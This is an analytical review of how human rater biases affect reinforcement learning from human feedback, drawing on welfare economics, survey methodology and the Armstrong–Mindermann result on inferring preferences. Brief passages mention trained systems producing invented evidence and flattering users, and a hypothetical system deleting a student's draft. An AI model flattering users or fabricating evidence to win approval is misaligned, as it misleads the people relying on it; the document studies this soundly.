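Thoma poses a dilemma about hidden preferences. If they are actual states of mind, then anyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is sometimes true but implausible as a general rule. If they are the preferences she would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. She might have no wish to read if she already knew everything on record, but we can't infer from this whether she wants to read today.

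Thoma's solution is to start from people's desires for particular features of the options, such as taste, healthiness and low cost. People infer their preferences between options from these desires, and they can reason badly when they do. She uses this idea to defend a method by the economists Bernheim and Rangel. In this method, an economist first discards choices only where the person clearly misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently. In the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices still vary with the context, the economist does not say which option is better for her.

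A developer could adapt this method by showing raters each pair of answers in both orders and recording a preference only if the rater picks the same answer both times, rather than whichever comes first. This correction is cautious because it never replaces a rater's choice with the opposite one. Thoma still questions overruling people's mistakes. If economists defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is not clear why they should overrule the same people about how to get it.

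In a later paper, *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that purification is futile in principle for people whose desires are vague, even if rationality requires precise and consistent preferences. She imagines someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. Flat A is small, with tasteful fixtures and a short commute. Flat B is large and close to nature, but has tacky fixtures and a long commute. After an annoying journey, he chooses A. In an estate agent's office full of pictures of nature, he chooses B. Rationality may require him to settle on one ranking, but it does not determine which, and his desires may not either. Until he settles on one, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for him by his own standards.

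A reward model cannot represent this situation. Giving both flats the same reward would mean he is indifferent between them, so taking one euro off the rent of Flat A should always make him choose A. But in the estate agent's office he would still choose B.

Thoma's argument also counts against training on raw choices. If a rater's preference is indeterminate, a reward model fitted to her uncorrected choice is as misleadingly precise as one fitted to a corrected choice. The argument that there is no determinate preference to recover therefore weakens the case for correction more than it supports using raw feedback. To defend raw feedback, its supporters must also assume that a rater's own choice should stand when nobody can say what she really wants. Many people will find this reasonable, since there is even less reason to rely on the developer's guess.

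### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describe the disagreement in terms of four axioms. Put informally, they are:

- Normative individualism: a person's own preferences are the standard for what is good for her.
- Behavioural context-independence: her choices do not vary with the context.
- Normative context-independence: the preferences that set the standard do not vary with the context.
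- Consumer sovereignty: her choices show what those preferences are.

Traditional welfare economics accepts all four axioms. Experiments such as the one with the mugs contradict the second, because they show that people's choices vary with the context. But if the preferences that matter never vary with the context, and a person's choices always match them, then her choices can't vary with it either. An economist who accepts the experimental results therefore has to give up another axiom too.

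Economists who purify preferences hold that some choices are mistakes, so they give up consumer sovereignty. Those who defer to choices keep consumer sovereignty but give up normative context-independence, so they must accept that cake may be better for Joe in the cafeteria and fruit better for him at home. A third option, open paternalism, is to give up normative individualism and judge people's lives by an outside standard such as health.

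Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that purification, or inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices, depends on the axiom of normative context-independence, which is hard to justify once behaviour depends on context. They call this an impossibility result, but they conclude only that a general method of purification might be impossible. Their argument still allows for correcting particular errors, such as choosing the more expensive energy tariff.

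If what raters want depends on the context, then it depends partly on the developer, who decides which answer appears first and how the question is worded. This is uncomfortable for people who would take feedback as given, because a developer who never corrects a comparison can still change the results by redesigning the page. Deferring to raters' choices limits the developer's power over the data only after it is collected.

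### Biases that may be sound rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that many of the supposed errors are errors. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines the "bias bias" as a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no verifiable error. A bias is a gap between people's average judgment and a norm, so a researcher who claims a bias must also show that the norm suits the situation. *The rationality wars* describes the constructive side of his programme, which identifies the mental shortcuts people use and the environments in which those shortcuts succeed.

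Gigerenzer's evidence includes a review of whether being irrational harms people. Among more than 100 studies of people who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the reviewers found none showing that anyone could exploit such a person through a cycle of trades. More than 1,000 studies had found that people's preferences reversed between choosing options and pricing them. These reversals and the harm they caused largely disappeared when people received financial feedback or others could profit from their inconsistency. Gigerenzer admits that the lack of evidence for harm does not prove there is none.

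The endowment effect, which CogBias includes, is a good test of Gigerenzer's argument. Psychologists usually explain it by loss aversion, since selling a mug feels like losing it. He cites a 2018 review by Gal and Rucker, which concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. If they are right, a developer who models loss aversion and subtracts it is using the wrong model. Whatever the explanation, it is still unclear whether the students were wrong to ask more than twice as much for the mug.

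No fixed ranking of goods could explain the behaviour of someone who never trades away anything she owns. She keeps a mug when someone offers her a pen and some money, but would keep the pen if she had started with that. Yet Infante and colleagues point out that nobody can exploit her with a series of trades, because she makes none. How good her rule is depends on where she uses it. It protects her from sellers who know more about their goods than she does, but she will miss some good deals. It gave the students no protection, because the experimenters were not trying to cheat them.

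Gigerenzer's argument largely succeeds for the endowment effect. Inconsistency alone does not justify marking the reluctant seller's answer as wrong. A developer who wants to train a system out of this bias needs evidence that the effect harms people in the situations where they will ask the system for advice.

The argument is weaker in other cases. In one of Gigerenzer's own examples, a tenth of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Most people cannot work out how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. Whole numbers make this easier. Of 100 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while 9 of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of those who test positive are ill. When 160 gynaecologists answered a similar question about breast cancer screening, 21% got it right from conditional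 probabilities, and 87% did after learning to convert them into whole numbers. Gigerenzer rightly takes this as evidence that people can learn to reason well. But most of the gynaecologists' first answers were wrong, so developers should not train a medical chatbot on them.

RLHF raises a further difficulty by changing the environment in which raters use their shortcuts. Trusting a detailed and confident answer probably works fairly well with people, since someone who knows little about a subject usually finds it hard to write about it at length. Training weakens this link between detail and knowledge by rewarding whatever raters approve of, including the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues found. A rule that works for judging people can therefore fail when raters apply it to a system trained on thousands of ratings that followed the same rule.

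### Whether uncorrected values are safe enough

The pragmatic argument applies regardless of who is right about raters' mistakes. Most people are impatient, averse to losses and open to flattery, yet others can live and work with them safely. An AI system that shared their values, faults included, would presumably be about as safe. Its faults would also be familiar, so users would know what to look for. A badly corrected system might have much stranger faults, and a correction aimed at the wrong raters can make an error worse, as in the Linda example.

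However, training on uncorrected feedback can exaggerate a bias, as it did in the experiments of Horter and colleagues, so the resulting system may not share its raters' values. A person with a slight weakness for flattery is safe enough, but a system that flatters at nearly every opportunity and talks to millions of people may not be.

The pragmatic argument is therefore more convincing when training is weak, and for biases that do little harm when training exaggerates them. Needlessly long answers waste users' time, whereas agreeing with a patient's false belief about her medicine may injure her. A developer could accept the argument for length and reject it for agreement without deciding whether raters have true preferences about either.

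### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shares many of these doubts about purified preferences but also objects to raw ones. It rejects the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore follow people's preferences. The paper argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean. Two raters may choose the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind, and the comparison does not record the difference. Some values may also lack a common scale, so that a single number could not weigh them against each other. Expected utility theory does not help, because it tests only whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are acceptable.

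"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than match people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. We already judge many professionals this way, including doctors. Pleasing patients is only part of a doctor's job, and a patient's annoyance at an honest diagnosis doesn't show that the doctor did badly.

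On this view, a rater's choice is evidence of how well an answer meets an agreed standard, and the rater can be wrong about that. If the standard includes honesty, a developer may discount a choice that rewards flattery without claiming that the rater secretly preferred the truth. This view permits more correction than any of the three arguments for leaving feedback alone, and it avoids the search for a hidden preference that troubled the economists. But the developer may not choose the standard alone. Stakeholders would have to agree on how much sympathy an assistant should show after a failed interview, and they may disagree about this as much as raters do.

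## The case for changing how feedback is collected

Some researchers would change how feedback is collected, rather than correct it afterwards or take it as given. If raters tend to prefer whichever answer they read first, the developer can vary the order. If a rater contradicts herself, the developer can ask which of her choices she stands by. She then makes any revisions herself, so nobody has to guess what she really prefers.

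Survey researchers treat bias by changing how they collect data. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out in *Position*, a paper for AI researchers, that few people in the field have any training in data collection. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is already a kind of survey, because developers elicit, filter and combine people's judgments. They find that it does badly by the standards of survey research. The weak points include whether the questions measure what developers intend, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

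D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, so the instructions partly determine the result before anyone judges an answer. Anyone who proposes to improve the questions has to account for this, since redesigning a survey gives the designer considerable influence over its results.

### Better questions and better conditions

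One simple change is to let raters say that they can't tell. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* notes that behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people routinely answer questions on which they have no opinion. A form that requires a choice between A and B records these non-attitudes in the same way as real preferences. The developer still has to decide how to use the "can't tell" answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters can't tell, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. If the developer drops the 60, A wins 75% of the choices, which at β = 1 implies a reward gap of 1.1. If the developer counts each of the 60 as half a vote for each response, A has 60% of the votes and the gap is 0.4.

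Randomising the order of answers corrects for the advantage of coming first. Suppose that advantage is worth 0.5 and the two answers are equally good. Then 62% of raters will choose whichever answer they read first, but if each comes first half the time, each will be chosen half the time. If one answer is better by 2, randomising the order gives an estimated gap of 1.91, which is close enough for most purposes. However, shuffling only corrects for biases caused by the page layout. It can't correct for a preference for long answers, because moving an answer doesn't change its length.

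Repeating a comparison later in the session shows how consistent a rater is. The 65% majority for the detailed answer in the earlier example could come from a sharply divided population or one where everyone has the same mild preference. If raters see the pair again and have forgotten their first choice, about 79% will repeat it in the divided population, but only about 55% in the mild one. Repetition can therefore separate honest disagreement from noise, but it won't expose a constant bias, because the rater will repeat that too.

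Raters can also be given more time and more information. In a survey touching on public benefits, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) asked people to commit to thoughtful answers, made sure they spent adequate time on each question, and removed anyone who finished in less than half the median time of a pilot. Such measures probably catch careless raters but may do less for people who try and still make mistakes. The raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues had instructions to check facts and still missed most of the errors.

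The most distinctive proposal is to show raters their own inconsistencies. If a rater compares a sympathetic and a blunt reply to a message about a failed interview, and prefers whichever she reads first, the developer can show her both choices and ask which she stands by, with "both" and "neither" among the options. Experimenters have studied how often people then change their answers, but the argument for asking doesn't depend on their becoming consistent. Nor does it assume a rational agent inside the rater, which Infante and colleagues objected to. Someone like Joe, who would regret either choice in the wrong setting, can say so, and the developer then learns that neither choice is a safe guide.

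### What raters believe about the system

Raters need to know some things about the AI system itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car with two routes to the same place. The shorter one runs along the edge of a cliff. A perfect driver should take it but a clumsy one should not, so a rater who wrongly thinks the car will drive perfectly may teach a clumsy car to take the cliff route.

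To see whether such beliefs affect real choices, they recruited 259 people to compare videos of simulated driving. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and successfully overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally, but quickly in one clip and cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

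People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

Before the analysis, Dandekar and colleagues removed 113 of the 259 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, such as a pair in which one car hits a guardrail. They then kept only the answers given with extremely high confidence, on the grounds that low confidence on online platforms often means someone is rushing. They may well be right, but this is a researcher's judgment about which answers should count, so even a study of better collection relied on correcting the data afterwards.

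They also prove a limit on how much a rater's mistaken belief can cost:

J(actual) ≥ J(ideal) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the total reward the trained system can expect, with each step's reward counting for γ times as much as the one before. The ideal system is the best that training could produce from the same set of comparisons. δ is the difference between the value the rater assigns to an action and the value she would assign if her beliefs about the system were correct. In the worst case, the system makes the resulting mistake at every step and loses δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, or δ/(1 − γ). This is 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99. If the rater is wrong about several actions, the limit depends on the largest error. A tighter version weights each error by how often the system encounters the situation, so if a situation takes up 5% of the system's discounted time, the system loses at most a twentieth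 as much from an error about it.

The proof assumes that raters choose without noise, that training fits every preference, and that the system stores a separate decision for each situation. A neural network doesn't store decisions separately, so a mistake about one situation can change its behaviour in others. The bound explains why beliefs about common situations matter most, but it doesn't give a figure for a chatbot.

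A simulation provides some evidence that systems learn better when raters have accurate beliefs about them. Dandekar and colleagues trained a system to cross a small grid with cliffs, and made it move at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They varied how often a simulated rater believed it moved at random. The correct belief produced the best system at three of the four levels. The exception was 10%, where a rater who believed the system never moved at random did better than one who knew the true rate, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47.

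The human experiment showed that a briefing can change raters' choices. It did not test whether an honest briefing improves the trained system, because both videos were chosen to push people in a particular direction and nobody saw a fair sample of the car's driving. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative, unfiltered examples of what the system currently does, and they consider it manipulation to hide its failures in order to steer the ratings. Showing such examples seems better than guessing afterwards what raters believed, at least where the developer can produce them.

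### Training raters to fit the algorithm

A more radical idea is to change how raters answer so that their answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes.

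There are two natural ways to judge a route. Suppose the destination is six moves away. In one clip, the car drives away from it for three moves and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. In the other, the car drives straight towards it for three moves, for a score of −3. A rater who adds up the points within each clip will prefer the first, while a rater who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second, because the first car is now nine moves away and can finish with at most 40 points, while the second will finish with 44. An algorithm built on one way of judging will misinterpret feedback from people who use the other.

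Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge in each way by showing the relevant number beside each clip, teaching people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| What the researchers changed | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging decisions |
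|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Yes | No |
| Reworded question | Yes, but small | Not significant |

The first row had about 40 people in each group, but the other results come from groups of nine or ten. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate decision quality and then learning a new game tired people, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. But people already tended to judge decisions without training, which left less room for a shift. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people significantly towards judging decisions.

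It is harder to say whether these changes improve the measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their methods change only how people express their underlying reward function, not the function itself. This is plausible in the game, because they had taught everyone the scoring rules and could compare what the algorithm learned with the right answer. The learned reward usually improved, but answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions better were not always more informative. In one case, people trained to add up points answered much more as the algorithm assumed, yet it learned a poorer reward from them than from people with no such training. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what that kind of answer can reveal.

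Nobody can tell chatbot raters how many points sympathy, candour and length are each worth. If raters learn to apply a rule and their choices change, the developer can't check whether they are expressing the values they already had more clearly or expressing the developer's. The game also couldn't show whether learning a rule reduces honest disagreement, because all the participants used the same scoring rules.

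Much depends on what raters are taught in training. Explaining that "better" means "more accurate" for this task clarifies which question they should answer, but they can still disagree about the answer. If they are also told that a sympathetic opening is padding, the answer has been settled for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of judgments under different questions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. A developer who asks about both the outcome and the decision learns more than one who trains all raters to answer the same way.

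### Tired and distressed raters

Raters' working conditions may also affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain may lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply, the overall share choosing it rises by three points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds only about 0.12 to the reward gap, but in the idealised model of training used earlier, with s at 5, it would multiply the odds of the supportive reply by 1.8.

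Shared conditions make the problem harder to notice. Developers often check quality by seeing whether raters agree, but raters under the same strain may agree closely. Large teams also provide less independent evidence than they appear to. To adjust for this, survey statisticians divide the total number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF.

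Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of strain in records developers already hold, such as session length, gaps between judgments, and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. Preferences that drift over a session, after allowing for changes in topic and instructions, would support the hypothesis, while stable preferences would weaken it. Their planned pilot, however, measures only the emotional style of published models and can't link that style to raters' working conditions. Most of the evidence that such work causes distress comes from content moderation, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers.

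Even so, the practical advice is sensible. Proper psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure to disturbing material would be good for raters whether or not they change the data. Preventing tiredness also spares the developer from estimating how much of a rater's preference for kindness is due to it.

### Framing, cost and old data

Every way of asking for feedback influences the answer. Metz and colleagues describe choosing between two outputs as a very limited form of feedback compared with the many ways people ordinarily teach one another. The driving game showed that even careful rewording can have unintended effects. Asking a rater which of two choices she stands by suggests that she should pick one, and she may invent a consistent view to comply.

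Supporters of better collection can word a question in several ways for different raters and see which results hold up. If raters prefer the sympathetic reply under every reasonable wording, the developer has much better grounds for training on that preference than one wording could provide. If the preference changes with the wording, the developer knows that the feedback doesn't settle the matter. This method won't remove a bias that affects every version, and someone has to choose the versions, so D'Alonzo and colleagues are right to ask for much more openness about how developers select and instruct raters.

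Cost is a more practical objection. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers often use simulated feedback because studies with real people are expensive and complex. Some improvements cost little, however. Showing each pair in random order is almost free, and repeating one comparison in ten adds about 10% to the number of judgments. Asking every rater about every pair in both orders doubles that number. It makes sense to reserve the expensive methods for questions where a bias could do real harm, such as medical advice.

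Demanding questions also change who answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people who abandoned the survey did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The survey had gone to academic communities and drew 26 responses. People with less patience or free time may have different values, which a developer would miss by listening only to those who finish. Deliberation may also favour articulate people, since someone who can't explain a sound view may give it up when asked to defend it. The developer can reduce this pressure by letting raters confirm or revise their answers in private, with one click and no explanation. Shorter sessions and paying raters for their time would help reduce dropout.

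The hardest case is feedback that already exists. A developer can't shuffle the answers that last year's raters compared or give those raters more time. Many of them will be impossible to find, and any who returned would be making a new judgment, perhaps after a year of using chatbots. Developers can replace old data as they train new systems, but they would have to pay for it again. It is cheaper to show new raters a sample of the old comparisons under better conditions and measure how much the results differ. But if the developer then uses that difference to adjust the rest of the old data, it is still correcting the original raters' feedback rather than having them revise it themselves.

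## Whether behaviour can show which part is bias and which part is value

To adjust old feedback, a developer has to decide how much of each choice came from bias and how much from what the rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone cannot determine this, even if the developer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. How much this result matters in practice depends on what we are willing to assume about people.

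### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

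Suppose Ben eats cake whenever someone offers it. Each row of this table explains his behaviour perfectly:

| Ben's planner | What he values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes the action with the highest reward | Eating 1, declining 0 | He eats |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | Eating −1, declining 0 | He eats |
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the rewards are | Everything 0 | He eats |

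Watching Ben in more situations does not help. If he turned the cake down when it cost $20, that would fit a competent Ben who would rather keep the money, a perverse Ben who hates keeping $20 even more than he hates cake, and an indifferent Ben who simply eats cake when it costs less than $20. Asking him does not help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a perverse Ben would give whichever answer he least wanted to give.

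The general proof uses the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Any reward function paired with this planner fits the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's principle that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a further premise. They contrast it with two milder ambiguities. Doubling all of a competent person's rewards changes none of her choices, but this is harmless because her ranking of the options stays the same. An observer may also have seen her in too few situations, which more observation can fix.

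The standard choice model has the same ambiguity. With β at 1 and a reward gap of 1 in favour of answer A, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. With β at −1 and a gap of 1 in favour of answer B, it still predicts that 73% will choose A, because the formula uses only the product of β and the gap. A developer who makes β positive is assuming that raters tend to choose what they value. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, but it does not come from the comparisons.

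A preference for longer answers raises the same problem. If 73% of raters choose the longer of two answers, a length bias of 0, 0.5 or 1.5 fits their choices equally well, even though a bias of 1.5 would mean that they value the shorter answer more. Collecting more comparisons will make the estimate of the combined effect of bias and value more precise, but it won't separate the two.

Economists who study choices over time have a similar difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare their methods with those AI researchers use to infer rewards from behaviour, and find that the two fields arrived at the same formula for the probability of a choice. AI researchers commonly interpret the randomness in the formula as noise in how the person chooses, whereas economists assume that she chooses the best option given circumstances the researcher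 cannot see. The 27% of raters who chose the shorter answer therefore made a mistake under the first interpretation, but had a reason that nobody recorded under the second. Both interpretations lead to the same predictions, so the data cannot show which is right.

Rawat and Rust also point out that economists can often predict behaviour without inferring preferences, as long as past conditions varied enough. They need preferences to judge whether a change would make people better off. Similarly, a developer needs to distinguish bias from value to correct raters' clicks, but not to predict them.

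### The cost of guessing wrong

A system that infers the wrong reward may do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the difference between the reward from the best possible policy and the reward from the system's policy.

Suppose an AI system has to decide whether to serve Ben cake. Getting what he wants is worth 1 to him, and getting what he doesn't want is worth −1. If the system serves cake and he doesn't want it, the regret is 2, the maximum. If the system tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whatever Ben wants, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to extend this to any set of situations. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum.

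Without assumptions, observing behaviour can never rule out this worst case, but that does not mean systems will usually do so badly.

### Why the simplest explanation may be a strange one

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By that measure, the strange explanations, such as a perverse Ben, count as very simple, even though they hardly seem so.

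If a planner and a reward fit a person's behaviour, a program for the pair can produce that behaviour with one added instruction to run the planner on the reward. The pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a line or two to that shortest program is also enough to build each pair in the table. The indifferent planner, for example, is the behaviour program with an instruction to ignore the reward. All the pairs in the table are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.

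This includes the explanation that Ben is a competent planner, which is also strange when applied to everything he does. It implies that he has never made a mistake, so if he misses his train, he must have wanted to miss it.

The same method can reverse a sensible account of what Ben wants. Suppose a psychologist finds a reward function and a planner with realistic biases that together explain his behaviour throughout his life. Someone could put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner to cancel it. In the new account, Ben wants the opposite of everything the psychologist thinks he wants, yet he behaves in exactly the same way. This account takes only a few more symbols to write down than the psychologist's.

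Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour and the bound on regret are both proved outright. The results about simplicity hold for programming languages in which the small additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the psychologist's account is the single symbol 0, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

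Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is considerably longer than the strange ones. They argue that it has to specify the size of every bias, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions of rationality on which cultures disagree, and on which even one person's views change over time. If they are right, a preference for simplicity does harm, because it favours the strange accounts. In the usual version, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so a sensible account that needs 20 more bits than a strange one starts out about a million times less likely. More data can't close this gap, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

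The conjecture is open to doubt, because people may really act by applying some way of planning to a set of wants. The shortest program for their behaviour might then contain both, and the sensible account would be about as short as the strange ones. Even so, simplicity would not single out the sensible account, because the account with the two minus signs would be about as short. The main conclusion therefore holds even if the conjecture is false.

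Other measures of simplicity also fail to separate bias from value. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the competent and perverse planners. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, under some further conditions, the problem remains when the measure includes a program's running time.

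Evidence from inside a person's head might separate bias from value better than behaviour can. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a strong hand against a confident opponent and decides to match his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may think he has the better hand and want to flatter him by losing. Someone who could read the program her brain runs would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so they would first have to work out which parts of the program represented the cards.

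### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. One such assumption, "People usually choose what they like", rules out the perverse Ben. They hope that a small set of these assumptions will make it possible to infer the rest from data, but they do not have a complete set.

Every correction discussed so far depends on assumptions of this kind. To conclude that the doughnut eater really preferred the café, Evans and colleagues assumed that the extra pull of a nearby doughnut was a bias and not part of what she valued. Horter and colleagues assumed that the least biased option in each question was the right one.

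A developer who takes feedback as given still faces this problem, because they have to assume either that raters make no systematic mistakes or that nobody should overrule raters who do.

### A biased user and an unbiased user who act alike

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a version of this ambiguity remains even for people who behave more ordinarily than a planner that ignores its reward. The paper considers a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, such as two AI tools, each with a fixed probability of success. She learns from experience using Thompson sampling. On each round, she draws a plausible success rate for each tool from her current beliefs and picks the tool with the higher draw. She therefore mostly uses the tool that seems better but sometimes tries the other. An observer sees which tool she picks but not whether it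 worked.

Now suppose that she misreads some of the results. She recognises a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If a tool's true success rate is μ, the rate she perceives is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4, u is 0.9 and v is 0.3. She perceives the better tool as succeeding 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 of the time, and the worse one 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the time. Now suppose an unbiased user has tools that really do succeed at rates of 0.78 and 0.54. If both users start with the same beliefs, each has the same chance of picking each tool as the other on the first round. Whichever tool they pick, they have the same chance of recording a success, and the same recorded result changes their beliefs in the same way. Their chances of picking each tool therefore also match on every later round.

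So no method that uses only the users' choices can identify the biased user more accurately than guessing. An observer who starts out thinking the odds are even will still think so after a million rounds. In simulations, statistical classifiers stayed at about 50% accuracy over up to 800 rounds, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, did the same over up to 400.

In this example the bias does little damage, since the user still prefers the better tool. But if u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, she would perceive the rates as 0.40 and 0.60 and prefer the worse tool. Her choices would then be identical to those of an unbiased user for whom that tool really was better.

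This depends on the observer not knowing the results. An observer who could see when each tool really failed would soon notice that the user was misreading failures. Developers can often check factual answers and computer programs this way, which is one reason errors of fact are easier to correct. There is no comparable record of whether a sympathetic reply succeeded.

### Staging failures to expose a bias

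An observer who can't learn enough by watching may learn more by interfering. Biechy and colleagues apply this idea to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the user always recognises a success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes, so she can get permanently stuck with a poor option. Over 1,000 simulated rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much through bad choices as unbiased users did. Whether choices alone could reveal this bias is still an open question.

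The test is to make an option fail on purpose many times in a row, then see whether the user still chooses it. Suppose the user begins as if she had seen a tool succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to work 5/6, or 83%, of the time. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased user will put its success rate at 5/22, or 23%, and will usually switch to something else. A user who mistakes all 16 failures for successes will put it at 21/22, or 95%, and keep using it.

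The test required users to keep using the failing tool, and in simulations with these starting beliefs it identified them correctly 95% of the time after about 16 rounds. A gentler version let users choose freely and made the tool fail only when they picked it. This version took about 27 rounds but gave unbiased users an average of 9.6 staged failures instead of 16.1.

However, these simulated users at first mistook more than 99.9% of failures for successes, which few real people would do. When the bias was weaker but users still missed most failures at first, the gentler test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, while the forced version reached it in about 24.

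Staged failures can also be useless against a fixed distortion like the one in the earlier example. If v is 0, the biased user sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one. She therefore sees a staged failure as her unbiased counterpart does, and their choices remain identical however many failures the observer stages. If v is 0.3, she will mistake about 6 of 20 staged failures for successes while the unbiased user will mistake none, so their choices begin to differ. Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how quickly an observer could tell them apart. By the same reasoning, staged successes should expose a user who often misses real ones, but the paper analyses only failures.

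The test harms the user, and it harms an unbiased user most. If she correctly believed that the tool worked 83% of the time, the test leaves her believing that it works 23% of the time. Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and destroy their trust. They would prohibit fabricated results and limit such tests to low-stakes settings in which people have consented and can verify the evidence that contradicts their beliefs. A developer could stay within those limits by showing a rater real errors in the confident answers she tends to prefer, then checking whether she still prefers such answers.

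Even a successful test depends on the normative assumption that the user cares only about success. Someone may keep using a failing tool out of habit or because they enjoy it for other reasons. People also talk to chatbots for company, so a lonely user who returns after 16 wrong answers is not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals could produce the same choices, and claim only that the test works if their model of the user is right.

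### Learning the bias from examples

Another approach is to have a system learn how people plan, without telling it which biases to expect. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk of assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A system that explains all her behaviour by impatience might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

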